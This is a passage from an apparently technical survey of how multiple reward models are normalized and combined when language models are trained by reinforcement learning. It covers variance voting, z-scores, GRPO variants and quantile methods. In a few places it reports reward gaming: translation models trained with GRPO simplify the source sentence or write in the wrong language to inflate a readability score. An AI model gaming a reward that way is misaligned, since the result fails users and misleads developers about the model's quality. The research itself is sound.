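Variance normalization also has an extreme case, in which rare failures get very large penalties. Suppose a safety check gives 0 to a share f of the reference answers and 1 to the rest. After z-scoring, failing the check lowers an answer's score by 1/√(f(1 − f)) points compared with passing. That is 2 points if half of the answers fail, about 10 if 1% fail and about 32 if 0.1% fail. A developer may want such a large penalty for instructions on making a weapon, but a check for misspelled headings would impose the same penalty if failures were equally rare.

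### Scores as vectors of equal length

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make equal say precise by treating a uniform theory, which gives every option the same score, as having no say. They measure any other theory's say by its distance from the nearest uniform theory.

With two options, each theory is a point in a plane, and the uniform theories form the diagonal line. A theory that scores the options −4 and 1 lies 3.54 from the diagonal, and one that scores them 3 and 4 lies 0.71 from it. The first has five times the say of the second until someone rescales them. With n options, the nearest uniform theory gives every option the mean score m, so the distance is

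√(Σ (u(y) − m)²) = √n · s,

where s is the standard deviation. The paper equates the distance with s itself. The missing factor √n makes no difference when all theories score the same options.

After we subtract the mean from each theory's scores, we can represent the theory as an arrow from the origin. Its direction represents what the theory favors, and its length represents how much the theory counts. Z-scoring makes all the arrows the same length without changing their directions.

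This argument assumes a finite number of equally weighted options and straight-line distance. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences along each coordinate, equal say means equal average distance from the median. If distance is the largest of those differences, equal say means equal ranges, and the same argument supports min-max normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that this reason isn't conclusive.

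### The value of a little more weight

Their other argument comes from the study of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose a decision-maker adds a tiny weight ε to theory u, which scores y higher than y′ by Δ. This changes the choice only if y′ led y in the other theories' combined score by less than about εΔ. The chance of such a narrow lead is roughly proportional to εΔ. When the choice does change, the chosen option's score under u rises by Δ, so the expected gain is proportional to εΔ². Averaged over all pairs of options, Δ² is twice the variance of u. The same extra weight therefore produces the same expected gain for every theory exactly when their variances are equal.

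If we count only how often a theory is decisive, and not how much it gains, equal say instead means that the average of |Δ|, the absolute difference between two options, is the same for every theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to count the gain, because a utilitarian cares less about winning a decision about a pinprick than one about a million lives.

The proof also assumes that, before the weights are known, every option is equally likely to be ahead, that near-ties have a positive and smoothly varying probability, and that the presence of one option in a decision is independent of which others are present. It measures each theory's gain on the normalized scale, so it shows that variance normalization is the only normalization that gives theories equal say when gains are measured on its own scale. The proof also requires the added weight to be tiny, which fits poorly with two reward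 models weighted 0.5 each.

### When exaggeration stops paying

With equal ranges, voters benefit from pushing their middle scores to the ends of the scale. With z-scores, this has a drawback, because it also increases the standard deviation by which the scores are divided. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on normalization with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that Cotton-Barratt showed that variance normalization resists lying, in a certain sense, when a voter doesn't know what the others want.

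The voting-power argument explains why. Suppose a person with true scores u reports scores v. The chance of changing the choice between y and y′ depends on the reported gap, while the benefit depends on the true gap. The expected gain is thus proportional to the average of

(v(y) − v(y′)) · (u(y) − u(y′)),

which is twice the covariance of v and u. If v must have a standard deviation of 1, the covariance is highest when v is simply u rescaled, so honesty is the best policy.

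In the six-answer example, A's supporters might give 10 to the answers they score above average (P, R and S) and 0 to the rest. This raises their expected gain by 26% under min-max normalization but lowers it by 4% under z-scores.

The calculation treats all pairs of answers as equally likely to be close contests. If some answers are more likely to be in contention, honest scoring remains the best strategy only if everyone agrees on how likely each one is and the variance weights the answers accordingly. Suppose everyone knows that only P and Q can win, but the z-scores still weight all six answers equally. With honest scores, Q leads by 1.33 to 1.12. If A's supporters instead report 10 for P, 0 for Q and 5 for everything else, the gap between P and Q on their reward grows from 2.1 to 3.5 standard deviations, and P wins.

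If B's supporters respond with 10 for Q, 0 for P and 5 for the rest, all six answers tie at zero, including U, whose honest scores were 1 and 0. Under min-max normalization, mutual exaggeration at least left P and Q ahead of the others. MacAskill and colleagues set tactical voting aside because moral theories are not agents and cannot misreport their scores. The same is true of objectives such as clarity, but a group of people can coordinate its labels to misreport its scores.

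### A probability distribution over options

Giving every option the same weight makes the result depend on how one counts options. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with two theories that score four options 18, 16, 6, 0 and 10, 4, 4, 22. Both have a variance of 54. If the last option is split into two with no morally relevant difference, such as flipping a switch to the left or to the right, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. The second theory then loses influence for no good reason. Min-max normalization avoids this problem because the ranges stay the same.

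They solve this by defining the variance over a probability distribution. If the last option had a probability of 1/4, its two versions get 1/8 each, and both variances stay at 54. Variance defined this way can also normalize many theories that have no best or worst option and therefore no range.

A policy is a probability distribution over answers. Two wordings of the same refusal split the probability that the policy gives to refusing, so a developer who samples from the policy doesn't have to decide whether they count as one answer or two. But the variances depend on which policy the developer samples from. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues face a similar choice between using a decision-maker's original or current beliefs about which options will arise. They choose the original beliefs because otherwise the scales would shift whenever the decision-maker learned something. The closest equivalent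 in training is to sample from the fixed reference policy.

*Moral Uncertainty* and the earlier paper disagree about whether the distribution should cover one decision or all of them, which the section "Measuring the scale on one prompt or across all prompts" discusses. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) extends variance voting to agents that make a series of decisions, which earlier work on the method had not considered. For each theory, it computes the variance of the scores across the available actions, then averages that variance over the situations the agent meets. The paper also derives a form of variance voting from a strategic voting scheme by letting each theory choose only the scale and offset of its true scores, instead of casting any vote.

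All the rewards need to be standardized on the same reference sample. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves that when voters each score only some of the options, normalizing each voter's scores separately and then combining them option by option can fail even if the voters agree. Suppose two people agree that six answers are worth 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, but one scores only the first three and the other only the last three. Z-scoring turns both sets of scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the answer worth 2 ranks above the answer worth 10. A developer who standardizes a helpfulness model on everyday questions and a harmlessness model on attempts to provoke abuse risks a similar distortion.

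### Doubts from a collaborator

Armstrong writes that the joint work "in a certain sense" failed, because no normalization turned out to be better than the others in every way. He compares five: equal ranges, equal variances, equal average differences between options, and equal distances from the mean to the best or to the worst option. All five violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and under each of them a voter can sometimes gain by lying. Min-max normalization (equal ranges), which he calls the dumbest, has all the other formal properties he examines. It treats mirror images alike and is unaffected by duplicate options or by irrelevant distinctions between situations.

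Variance normalization lacks the last property, which worries Armstrong more than the problem of duplicates. Suppose an agent faces one of two equally likely situations. Its action affects only reward A in the first and only reward B in the second. The options are complete plans that specify an action for each situation. Suppose the second situation is then split into two equally likely versions that differ only in the color of some ink, which affects neither reward. A randomly chosen plan may act well in one version and badly in the other, so the results partly cancel out. This halves B's variance over plans, and variance normalization therefore raises B's weight by 41%.

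This is a problem for variances measured over whole policies, but z-scores for reward models are usually computed from individual answers. Splitting a prompt into two equivalent versions, each half as frequent, doesn't change the distribution of scores over the pooled answers.

Armstrong doesn't endorse min-max normalization either. He doubts that the worst possible outcome should affect the scale, and suspects that letting it do so invites extortion. Equalizing the distance from the mean to the best policy appeals to him most, since an agent's job is to improve on random behavior, but that method fails the mirror-image test.

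A commenter on his essay argues that variance is practical because one can estimate it by sampling. With 100 normally distributed scores, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 7%, while the range varies by about 12% around its average. Unlike the range, the estimated standard deviation also converges as the sample grows.

### Z-scores computed once from a data set

The simplest way to implement z-scores is to compute each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from a fixed data set, and use them throughout training. *Rewards-in-Context*, a 2024 method that puts scores into the prompt, did this to keep the scores distinguishable rather than to give the rewards equal influence. Yang and colleagues wrote each score to one decimal place, so without rescaling, a reward with a standard deviation of 0.02 would have appeared as nearly the same number in every prompt. Their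 training never added the rewards together, so the method was not variance voting.

*SCORE*, the 2025 audio method, also uses fixed statistics, but its stated aim is to give its two rewards equal influence. Dividing the production-quality score by 10 would give both rewards the same nominal range, but the paper's plots show that their means and variances would still differ widely.

Other recent methods update the statistics during training. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, from November 2026, standardizes two bonus rewards within each batch, multiplies them by 0.1 and adds them to a main quality score. It doesn't standardize the main score, so how much the bonuses vary relative to it depends on the main score's spread. Each weighted bonus has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it varies a fifth as much as a main score with a standard deviation of 0.5, and just as much as one with a standard deviation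 of 0.1. *DARC* recomputes the statistics for every prompt, which the next section examines.

### When z-scores amount to variance voting

A sum of z-scores has the form

W(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (rᵢ(y) − mᵢ) / sᵢ.

This is variance voting if the weights wᵢ are the shares of influence that the groups or objectives should have, and if all the means mᵢ and standard deviations sᵢ come from one reference sample that represents the chosen distribution over options. The developer must also use the same sᵢ for every answer in a comparison.

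Rewards that barely vary need separate treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave a theory's scores unchanged if it gives every option the same score, since such a theory can't affect the decision. But a reward model whose scores differ only in the third decimal place has as much influence after normalization as any other, even if those differences are noise. The constant that developers add to the standard deviation is too small to prevent this.

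Variance voting picks a single best option, while training with a KL penalty shifts probabilities. Equal say still has a concrete meaning in such training if the reference sample comes from the reference policy. For small shifts and uncorrelated rewards, the exact solution in the first section raises the average of each z-scored reward by about wᵢ/β. With two weights of 0.5 and β = 5, both averages rise by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

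Correlated rewards reinforce each other. If two of three equally weighted reward models give identical scores and the third is unrelated to them, the average reward from each of the first two rises twice as much as that from the third. A developer who trains separate models for politeness and friendliness may therefore count one concern twice, even though all the variances are equal.

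## Normalizing each reward within a group of sampled answers

*DARC* standardizes rewards separately for every prompt, and group-based training makes this easy. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each prompt, so the group can serve as the reference sample. The developer doesn't have to prepare a data set, and the statistics update as the policy changes.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proposed z-scoring each reward within the group and then adding the results. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed nearly the same method. Both teams object to the usual order of adding the rewards first and then normalizing the total.

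### Adding before or after normalizing

Let S(y) = r₁(y) + … + rₙ(y) be the total reward of answer y, with mean m and standard deviation s in the group. The GRPO formula from the first section then becomes

GRPO advantage = (S(y) − m) / s.

MO-GRPO normalizes each reward with its own mean and standard deviation before adding:

MO-GRPO advantage = (r₁(y) − m₁) / s₁ + … + (rₙ(y) − mₙ) / sₙ.

GDPO allows a weight for each term and then rescales the result once more:

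Z(y) = w₁ · (r₁(y) − m₁) / s₁ + … + wₙ · (rₙ(y) − mₙ) / sₙ

GDPO advantage = (Z(y) − M) / (D + ε),

where M and D are the mean and standard deviation of Z over all answers in the training batch, and ε is a small constant. The sum of n uncorrelated z-scores has a standard deviation of √n, so without the last step every additional reward would enlarge the updates. Since Z averages zero within each group, M is zero too, and the step simply multiplies all advantages in the batch by the same number. When Liu and colleagues left it out, training sometimes failed to converge.

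The z-score sums in the first section's table, such as 1.12 for P and 1.33 for Q, are the MO-GRPO advantages for that group of six answers. Doubling reward A's scores changes GRPO's advantages enough to put P ahead of Q, but it does not change MO-GRPO's advantages.

### How strongly each reward affects the update

Ichihara and colleagues measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. This is sensible because a small update raises each reward's average, measured in that reward's standard deviations, roughly in proportion to this correlation.

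Take two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a variance of 1 + 25 = 26 and a standard deviation of 5.10. Normalizing the sum doesn't affect correlations, so GRPO's advantage correlates with each reward exactly as the sum does. The covariance of the first reward with the sum is its own variance, 1, which gives a correlation of 1 / (1 × 5.10) = 0.20. For the second reward it is 25 / (5 × 5.10) = 0.98. In general,

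correlation of rᵢ with the GRPO advantage = (sᵢ² + sum of rᵢ's covariances with the other rewards) / (sᵢ · s).

MO-GRPO first gives both rewards a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then has a standard deviation of √2, and each reward's correlation with it is 1/√2 = 0.71. With n uncorrelated rewards, the figure is 1/√n for each. The general formula is

correlation of rᵢ with the MO-GRPO advantage = (1 + Zᵢ) / √(n + Y),

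where Zᵢ is the sum of rᵢ's correlations with the other rewards, and Y is the sum of all the Zᵢ. Ichihara and colleagues prove both formulas for infinitely large groups. For a finite group they hold with the statistics of that group, which vary by chance. An estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 18% with 16 normally distributed scores and by about 39% with 4, so the rewards' relative weights fluctuate from prompt to prompt.

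In a simulation, a policy chose among 50 options, and three rewards measured each option's value with random noise that had a standard deviation of 10 for the first reward, 1 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The second reward also included a negative multiple of the first. GRPO and Dr. GRPO (the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation) improved the second and third rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. Equalizing the variances helped in this case because the reward that varied most was also the noisiest.

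### Duplicate rewards

With two rewards, the formula gives both the same correlation, whatever their relation to each other. With three or more, it doesn't. Take the previous section's case of two identical rewards, here politeness and friendliness, and an unrelated third, here accuracy. Politeness and friendliness each have Z = 1, accuracy has Z = 0, and Y = 2. The correlations are

2/√5 = 0.89 for politeness and friendliness, and 1/√5 = 0.45 for accuracy.

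A reward can even be negatively correlated with the advantage it contributes to. If the three rewards are weighted equally and the third, conciseness, has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two, its correlation with the advantage is −0.12. Training would then tend to make answers less concise.

Whether duplicates should count twice depends on what the rewards represent. Two groups of people with the same preferences have a claim to twice the influence of one group, but two objectives that measure the same quality don't. A developer who notices that two objectives overlap in this way can halve each objective's weight, which brings all the correlations in the first example to 0.71.

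Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, correct automatically for overlap between rewards. They collect an answer's normalized scores in a vector and multiply it by the inverse square root of the scores' covariance matrix, which they estimate with a running average over training batches. This operation, called whitening, makes the scores uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. When they added it to GDPO's z-scores, five of seven benchmark scores rose, one fell and one stayed the same. The model followed 81.3% of explicit instructions, up from 78.6%.

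Whitening only partly corrects for duplicate rewards. For two rewards with correlation ρ that are uncorrelated with the rest, it divides their combined score by √(1 + ρ). As politeness and friendliness become nearly identical, their correlations with the advantage fall to 0.82 and accuracy's rises to 0.58. The pair still counts for more than accuracy because whitening treats two almost identical rewards as separate dimensions.

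### Readable translations that were not in Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on translation from English, using texts from the WMT machine translation conferences. One reward, BLEURT, measures accuracy by comparing a translation with a reference. For Japanese, the other was jReadability, which measures how easy a text is to read. To evaluate the results, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model, considering both accuracy and readability. The results for Llama, a model with about 3 billion parameters, were:

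| Training method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy. Llama first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually simplified the English sentence instead of translating it. One such answer scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 for accuracy. MO-GRPO's translation of the same sentence scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

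The correlation formula explains the direction of this failure. On the 2024 test texts, the standard deviation of Llama's readability scores was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of its accuracy scores, depending on the type of text. If the ratio within a group is 3 and the rewards are uncorrelated, GRPO's advantage has a correlation of 0.95 with readability and 0.32 with accuracy.

Translation into Chinese, with a different readability measure, gave similar results. The untrained Llama model failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of its answers. GRPO raised this to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. But when Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for answers in the wrong language, GRPO's share of such answers fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. So most of MO-GRPO's advantage in this experiment came from reducing the influence of a reward with a loophole,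 and closing the loophole worked about as well.

The win rates also reflect more than the balance between the two rewards. With another model, Qwen, MO-GRPO won 88.8% of the comparisons, although its average accuracy was the same as the untrained model's and its readability only 0.01 higher. The judge must have noticed differences that these averages don't capture. (Statistics fixed before training also prevented the collapse. The section "Measuring the scale on one prompt or across all prompts" compares the two approaches.)

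On general instructions, MO-GRPO barely changed the model's scores on either reward. One reward was a reward model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other measured how close an answer stayed to a reference length. With Qwen, GRPO raised the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.36, while MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider it right to stay near the original model when both rewards matter and they conflict. However, opposed z-scores cancel out even when a modest loss on one reward would bring a large gain on the other. The extreme case is a group of two answers, where each z-score depends only on which answer scored higher. If two equally weighted rewards favor different answers in such a group, both answers get an advantage of zero, however large the gaps in reward.

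### The collapse argument

Liu and colleagues give a different reason for normalizing each reward before adding them, which applies even when all rewards have the same scale. Suppose a group has two answers and each of two rewards is 0 or 1. In one group, the first answer satisfies neither criterion and the second satisfies one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another, the first answer again satisfies neither but the second satisfies both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO normalizes the totals, which turns both pairs into −0.71 and 0.71. Liu and colleagues call this a collapse, since satisfying two criteria should give a stronger signal than satisfying one. Before its batch step, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first group and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

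Dr. GRPO also distinguishes these two cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. But when Liu and colleagues counted the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, Dr. GRPO produced only slightly more than GRPO in larger groups, and GDPO produced far more.

More distinct values aren't necessarily better. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), who train models to describe images in *BalCapRL*, extend the argument to continuous rewards by pointing out that GRPO always gives two answers with the same total the same advantage. But a developer who chose the weights deliberately has already decided that such answers are equally good. GDPO separates them according to how much each reward happens to vary in the group.

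In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, GDPO's advantages are all zero, just like GRPO's, although they state otherwise. Three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another, so every total is 1. When two rewards have a constant total, one falls exactly as much as the other rises, so their z-scores cancel. With three rewards, GDPO's advantages can be nonzero even when every total is the same. Suppose four answers each satisfy one of three criteria: the first two satisfy the same one, and the third and fourth each satisfy a different one of the other two. GDPO's sums of z-scores are −0.15 for the first two answers and 0.15 for the others, which favors the criteria that fewer answers satisfied. This helps if those criteria are difficult and worth learning, but a criterion that few answers satisfy isn't necessarily important.

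### GDPO's results in tool use, mathematics and coding

In the first experiment, models learned to call software tools, such as a weather service, in a required format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues trained each model five times and averaged the results:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
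| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without standard deviations | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's gains are modest compared with the failure of the run without standard deviations, which never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute that failure to instability. Another likely cause is that, without dividing by the standard deviation, prompts with larger reward differences have more influence on training. Suppose four answers to a prompt are equally correct and only one has the right format. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 1.7, the same as a lone success on any other prompt. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the answer gets 0.75, while a lone correct answer on another prompt can get 4.5. The correctness reward then overwhelms the format reward across the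 batch, even though both methods rank the answers to each prompt identically.

In mathematics, Liu and colleagues rewarded models for giving a correct final answer and for using at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They trained three models and tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO kept more answers within the limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in 10, less accurate in 4 and tied in 1. The largest difference in accuracy was on AIME, a difficult competition for school students. The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, solved 29.8% of the problems before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of its answers that exceeded the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and to 6.5% with GDPO.

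GRPO's accuracy reward also began to decline after about 400 training steps, while GDPO's kept rising. But GRPO was slightly more accurate in some cases, for example by 0.9 points with Qwen3-4B on AMC, an easier competition. (The section "How much the choice of normalization changes the trained policy" describes an experiment with different weights for the length reward.)

In coding, GDPO's lead over GRPO depended on the number of rewards. Liu and colleagues first used two rewards, one for the share of test cases passed and one for length that counted only for fully correct programs. GDPO's pass rate was then 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When they added a third reward, for programs that run without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, and GRPO was ahead on two benchmarks by 0.3 and 0.1 points. GDPO's programs had fewer errors, and its answers exceeded the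 length limit less often.

### Tests by other research groups

Four other research groups have compared GDPO, or its way of normalizing, with adding the rewards first. Ye and colleagues compared them on image descriptions, and Bai and colleagues on a mixture of tasks. The other two comparisons are in papers that propose rival methods. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) covers models trained to write code, and *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers mathematics and tool calls. The table shows a selection of the scores, where higher is better.

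| Test | Untrained | Add first | Normalize first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues: correct and complete image descriptions | 43.3 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Bai and colleagues: following explicit instructions | 72.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| Bai and colleagues: AIME 2024 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 58.5 |
| Hu and colleagues: four coding tests, 1.5 billion parameters | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| Hu and colleagues: four coding tests, 7 billion parameters | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 |
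| Jiang and colleagues: accuracy of tool calls, 7 billion parameters | 47.8 | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues: five mathematics tests, 4 billion parameters | 25.8 | 39.0 | 13.4 |

Ye and colleagues found the clearest benefit from normalizing each reward separately. Their rewards measured how many of a description's statements were correct, how much of a reference description it covered, and how well it read. When they added the rewards before normalizing, the model did worse on all three benchmarks than before training. Its descriptions also became about a quarter shorter, possibly because a short text contains fewer mistakes.

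By contrast, in the mathematics experiments of Jiang and colleagues, GDPO left the model far less accurate than before training, although 97.8% of its answers met the length limit. A larger model's accuracy fell from 33.3% to 14.7%. Separate z-scores alone can't be the cause, because they also ran them without GDPO's batch step and got accuracies of 38.8% and 45.4%, nearly the same as when they added the rewards before normalizing. The batch step may have contributed. If most groups are uniform, with every answer correct and short or every answer wrong and short, their advantages are zero and the batch's standard deviation is small. Dividing by it then enlarges the updates from the few groups that vary.

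Across these tests, normalizing first usually changed the scores by a few points in either direction. The large benefits came where adding first had made the model worse than it was before training.

### Two rivals that keep the raw total

CorrGRPO and DVAO, both from 2026, keep the raw total in the numerator and change only what GRPO divides it by. CorrGRPO uses the correlations between the rewards:

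CorrGRPO advantage = (S(y) − m) / (√(sum of all entries in the correlation matrix) + ε).

The sum under the root is n for n uncorrelated rewards and n² for n identical ones. Hu and colleagues point out that GRPO's denominator also depends on correlations, because the variance of a total is the sum of all variances and covariances. Rewards with large variances dominate that sum, whereas every pair counts equally in the correlation matrix. In their example with three rewards, one reward has little correlation with the other two, but its variance makes up 91% of GRPO's sum.

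The denominator is the same for all answers to a prompt, so CorrGRPO multiplies GRPO's advantages for that prompt by one positive number. Hu and colleagues prove that the reward part of each prompt's update keeps its direction. CorrGRPO therefore changes how much each prompt counts, but not how the rewards trade off within a prompt. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the advantage remain 0.20 and 0.98. Duplicated rewards also keep their extra influence. Hu and colleagues note that duplicating a single reward does not double the advantage, but the same is true of GRPO.

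In coding experiments with seven rewards, CorrGRPO had the highest average score at all four model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. CorrGRPO's largest lead was on a set of 228 programming problems, where it solved 24.1% and the others about 16%. Using CorrGRPO's correlation-based denominator in GDPO's batch step lowered GDPO's average from 48.9% to 48.2%.

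DVAO starts from separate z-scores but multiplies each reward's weight by its standard deviation in the group:

DVAO advantage = Σₖ wₖ sₖ · (rₖ(y) − mₖ) / sₖ ÷ Σₖ wₖ sₖ.

The sₖ in the numerator cancel, which leaves

DVAO advantage = Σₖ wₖ (rₖ(y) − mₖ) / Σₖ wₖ sₖ.

This is the same numerator GRPO uses for a weighted total. GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of the total, while DVAO divides it by the weighted sum of the individual rewards' standard deviations, which is at least as large. For two equally weighted rewards with equal variances, DVAO's advantages are 71% as large as GRPO's if the rewards are uncorrelated and 32% as large if their correlation is −0.8. DVAO therefore makes smaller updates on prompts where the rewards conflict.

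Jiang and colleagues report that DVAO raised average accuracy on the mathematics tests to 42.2% for the smaller model and 47.5% for the larger one, compared with 39.0% and 46.3% for GRPO with summed rewards. With DVAO, more than 99.9% of answers stayed within the length limit. Training the larger model on accuracy alone raised its accuracy to 52.6%, but only 63.5% of its answers met the limit.

Neither method corrects for arbitrary scales. If a developer multiplies one reward by 10, both give it ten times as much weight relative to the others. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by keeping every reward between 0 and 1, and Hu and colleagues choose the weights of their seven coding rewards by hand. Their results suggest that when the developer has reason to trust the raw units, changing the relative size of updates for different prompts can help as much as equalizing variances.

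### Rewards that barely vary within a group

As the previous section noted, z-scoring gives every reward the same influence, even one that barely varies. A reward that varies widely across prompts can still barely vary within a group. Suppose a harmlessness model scores eight answers to a question about the capital of France. All are harmless, and the scores differ by only a few hundredths because of irrelevant differences in wording. On a request for help with a weapon, the same model's scores might differ by several points. Z-scoring within each group gives both sets of scores a standard deviation of 1.

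MO-GRPO's code adds a constant of 0.0001 to each standard deviation. A reward with a standard deviation of 0.001 in the group therefore has a standard deviation of 0.91 after normalization, instead of 1. The constant reduces a reward's influence by half or more only if its standard deviation is below about 0.0001, and whether it is that small depends on the reward's arbitrary units.

For a reward of zeros and ones, the influence jumps. If all 16 answers in a group pass a check, the check has a standard deviation of zero and contributes nothing. If 15 pass, the one that fails gets a z-score of −3.9, the lowest possible in a group of that size. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers are correct and one of the correct ones is slightly too long:

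| Answer | Raw total | GRPO advantage | MO-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |

GRPO treats the long correct answer the same as the wrong ones, as the equal weights imply. MO-GRPO discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly as a wrong one, and GDPO's batch step would preserve this ratio. This may help explain why GDPO met the length limits so reliably, since each remaining violation gets a very large penalty once nearly all answers are short enough.

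Such penalties are risky when the checker makes mistakes. If it wrongly fails 1% of acceptable answers, about 15% of groups with 16 acceptable answers will contain at least one false failure. If a group contains exactly one, that answer gets the full −3.9. Bai and colleagues measure how concentrated the advantages are by each answer's share of the group's total absolute advantage. For a single reward with one failure, the failing answer's share is half, however large the group. They replace z-scores with a form of quantiles, described in the next section.

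DVAO avoids the problem by giving less weight to rewards that vary little in the group. Jiang and colleagues assume that a wide spread indicates a strong learning signal and that a narrow one is mostly noise, but they acknowledge that a badly designed reward can vary widely because of noise. In MO-GRPO's simulation, the reward that varied most was also the noisiest, so weighting by spread would have given it the most influence. Because the standard deviation alone can't distinguish signal from noise, a developer could estimate the noise separately, for example by scoring several paraphrases of the same answer, and leave a reward out of any group where its spread is no larger than the noise.

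## Ranks and quantiles

Min-max normalization and z-scores rescale a reward model's scores but keep the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If those gaps are unreliable, the combined score is too. A Bradley-Terry gap depends partly on how consistent the labelers were, and large gaps are especially hard to measure. A gap of 6 means labelers prefer the better answer by about 400 to 1, and a gap of 12 by about 160,000 to 1. Direct comparisons could hardly distinguish the two, so the size of a large gap comes mostly from extrapolation.

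Some researchers therefore use only the order of the answers. *GOPO* (2026), a variant of GRPO for tasks without checkable solutions, gives the answer ranked k-th in a group of G an advantage of

2 − 4(k − 1) / (G − 1).

In a group of six answers, the advantages are 2, 1.2, 0.4, −0.4, −1.2 and −2, whatever the scores were. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) instead spaces the ranks evenly between 0 and 1, so that shifts in a reward model's scores don't disturb training. A developer with several reward models could rank the answers on each one and add the ranks.

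### Quantiles against the reference policy

Ranks within a group depend on which few answers the policy happened to sample. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, compare each answer with everything the reference policy might have written:

C(x, y) = P(r(x, z) ≤ r(x, y)), where z is an answer drawn from the reference policy for the prompt x.

This is quantile normalization with the whole reference policy as the reference sample. If C is 0.8, the answer scores at least as high as 80% of the answers the model gave before reward training. C is therefore a win rate, the chance that the reward model scores y above a randomly drawn reference answer. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, which matters only when ties are common.

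They prove three properties of C. An answer with a higher reward never gets a lower C. C also stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the reward, such as doubling, cubing or exponentiating every score. Min-max normalization and z-scores cancel only affine transformations, whereas quantiles also undo distortions that stretch one part of the scale more than another.

If the rewards are continuous, so that ties practically never occur, C is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over the reference policy's answers. For example, an answer has a C of at most 0.3 exactly when its reward is in the lowest 30% of the reference policy's rewards, which happens 30% of the time. The same holds for every other threshold between 0 and 1, every prompt and every continuous reward model.

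After conversion to quantiles, every reward has a range of 1, a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29 on the reference policy's answers, so the developer no longer has to choose between equal ranges and equal variances. The equality also holds for large changes in the policy, which z-scores don't guarantee. For example, if two statistically independent rewards each have a weight of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exact solution from the first section raises the average quantile of each reward from 0.5 to 0.81, regardless of how its original scores were distributed.

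Quantiles also make the weights easier to interpret. The average of C over a policy's answers is that policy's win rate against the reference policy, so the average of a weighted sum of quantiles is a weighted sum of win rates. If harmlessness has twice the weight of clarity, the developer accepts a loss of up to two percentage points in the clarity win rate for a gain of one point in the harmlessness win rate.

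But when a reward barely varies on a prompt, as in the earlier example of harmless answers about the capital of France, uniform quantiles spread meaningless differences over the full scale from 0 to 1, much as z-scores within a group do. Quantiles also compress the differences among very good answers. If scores are normally distributed, moving from the mean to one standard deviation above it passes 34% of the reference answers, while moving from two standard deviations above the mean to three passes only 2%, so the same gain in score counts about one sixteenth as much. This can discourage a policy from pushing one reward to extremes, but it also hides real improvements.

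Bai and colleagues use a compromise, called Magnitude-Aware Quantile normalization, within each group of sampled answers. They sort the scores, let the distance between neighboring answers depend partly on the gap between their scores, and compress large gaps. A single outlier then can't take up most of the group's advantage, as it can with z-scores, but nearly equal answers stay closer together than pure ranks would place them. (Another compromise, a batch-based sigmoid that approaches ranks, comes up in the section "How much the choice of normalization changes the trained policy".)

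### An exact normalizing constant

A known distribution also solves a computational problem. Written in full, the exact solution is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

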